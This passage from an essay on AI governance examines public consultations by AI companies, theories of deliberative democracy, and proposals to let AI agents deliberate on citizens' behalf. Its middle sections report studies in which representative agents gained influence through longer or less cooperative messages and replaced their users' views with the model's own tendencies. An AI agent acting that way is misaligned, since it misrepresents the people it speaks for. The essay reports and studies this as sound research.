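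| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Prompts and ready-made answers | Reviewed it internally and adopted some changes |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Six companies and the Stanford lab | 503 Americans and Indians | Briefing that outsiders had checked, and expert answers | Published it |
| Colorado's AI law, 2025 | The Stanford lab | 254 Americans | The proposals in the law | Published it |

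The government's panel was no better than the companies' forums, and its participants had worse information than those at the Industry-Wide Forum. None of the organisers had to act on the participants' conclusions.

### What deliberation requires

Theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a decision is legitimate if it results from free and equal people exchanging reasons, and not merely from adding up their existing preferences. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) says that people must at least contribute without coercion, with adequate information, and with regard for others. By that standard, Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises were not deliberation, because participants voted or ranked without discussing anything with one another. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) says most such platforms offer "improved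 surveys rather than deliberative tools".

Meta's forums do much better, since people learn, talk and often change their minds. Fishkin claims that the result shows what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the issue. But participants judge proposals that others have written, and Reber, who collaborates with Fishkin's lab, objects that deliberative polls leave people no room to work out their own.

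The philosopher Cristina Lafont worries that accepting a small panel's conclusion would require blind deference from most citizens, who did not take part, did not hear the arguments and cannot vote the members out. Petit and Oleart quote her: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." The problem she describes would become more serious if panels had power, whereas the usual complaint is that they have none.

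The two complaints are compatible, because a panel can have influence without having the last word. In 2004 British Columbia asked some 160 randomly chosen citizens to propose a new voting system, and the province held a referendum on it the following year. The proposal won almost 58 per cent of the vote but needed 60 to pass. The panel did the detailed work, and everyone else could debate it and then decide. This also fits Habermas's later theory, in which informal public debate raises problems and reasons, and parliaments and courts turn them into decisions that they have to justify. A panel plays no part in either process if nobody debates its report.

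### AI agents in place of citizens

Panels are slow and reach few people. Landemore proposes to begin with a worldwide consultation in which the leading companies' models ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do. People would then correct the first draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would follow if there was time. She recognises that the models would be made by companies with a stake in the outcome, and that the models' values can be more extreme than those of any country's average citizen.

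Some researchers want to go further and let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). Each agent interviews a person about a topic and then represents that person in a discussion with other agents. The study had 746 Americans go through three procedures for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one they joined the discussion themselves, in another an agent spoke for them, and in the third a single AI system interviewed them and decided alone.

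On a scale of one to ten, people rated taking part themselves 7.6 on average, the agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single system and taking part in person on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 per cent on perceived fairness. But even those who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a panel of people. When asked to imagine discussing the matter with other humans, participants split evenly between that and sending an agent.

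In a separate test with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents gained influence in ways unrelated to the quality of their arguments. They moved the final budget further towards their own side if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude had more influence than those built on four other companies' models. If agents represented citizens in a real consultation, the choice of supplier could therefore change the outcome.

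Agents may also lose what is distinctive about the people they represent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents join debates while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The interview group had only 33 opinions, and similar wording can hide different views, but the result suggests that the model's own tendencies fill the gaps when an agent lacks information about its user.

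These faults may be fixable, but there is a deeper problem. In Habermas's theory, people form their opinions during debate, by hearing objections and having to answer them. Somebody who sends an agent misses that, and in the DeepMind experiment people changed their own budgets less when an agent spoke for them than when they took part (13.9 percentage points against 15.4). The difference is small, and people who would otherwise have no say might reasonably accept it. Revel, who now works at Meta, and Pénigaud suggest a sensible limit. They support using AI to help people reflect and to show a public where it agrees and disagrees, but never to legitimise a binding decision.

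Anthis and colleagues also think agents are useful when a policy depends on information that companies or governments cannot share. Suppose Alder, the fictional company, shows a thousand citizens' agents its secret test results, and the agents approve its new model. No citizen could find out why, or tell whether their agent had argued well. Alder would have public approval for a decision the public could not examine, which is a purer form of acclamation than Habermas described.

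### What a company would have to change

*Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) proposes a framework for judging how democratically an organisation makes the decisions in a given area. This is a better unit than the single event, since a company can run an excellent forum on chatbot manners while executives decide everything important elsewhere. For a consultation to count as deliberation about a decision, a company would have to do the following:

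- Name the decision beforehand, hold the consultation before taking it, and allow "don't do it" as an answer.
- Let participants add questions and write proposals, as they could with Anthropic's statements, and discuss them with one another, as they do in Meta's forums.
- Have somebody else choose the participants and experts, with critics among them, and disclose who pays.
- Show participants and outside specialists the evidence that the decision rests on, with only truly dangerous details removed.
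- Publish the recommendations before deciding, so that journalists, campaigners and legislators can take them up.
- Reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, accept it or give reasons, and let an outside body check whether the company did what it accepted.

Most of these steps already exist somewhere. The last is the most important and the rarest. Under it, the company could still refuse what a random sample of the public asked for, but it would have to do so publicly and give reasons that others could challenge.

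Alder, for example, has promised not to release a model that gives "serious help" to someone making a biological weapon. It could ask 150 people to spend three weekends discussing what should count as serious help and whether a particular model should be released before better tests are ready. They would hear from Alder's staff and from biologists who think its tests are too easy. If they recommended waiting three months, Alder would have 30 days to postpone the release or explain why it would not. This process would cost little by the industry's standards, but it could delay a product, a risk that none of the companies' consultations so far seems to have carried.

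Opinion research published by Anthropic found that only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Even Alder's improved consultation may not satisfy the other 85 per cent, because Alder would still make the final decision. A legislature could use the same panel and evidence to write a rule that binds both Alder and its competitors.
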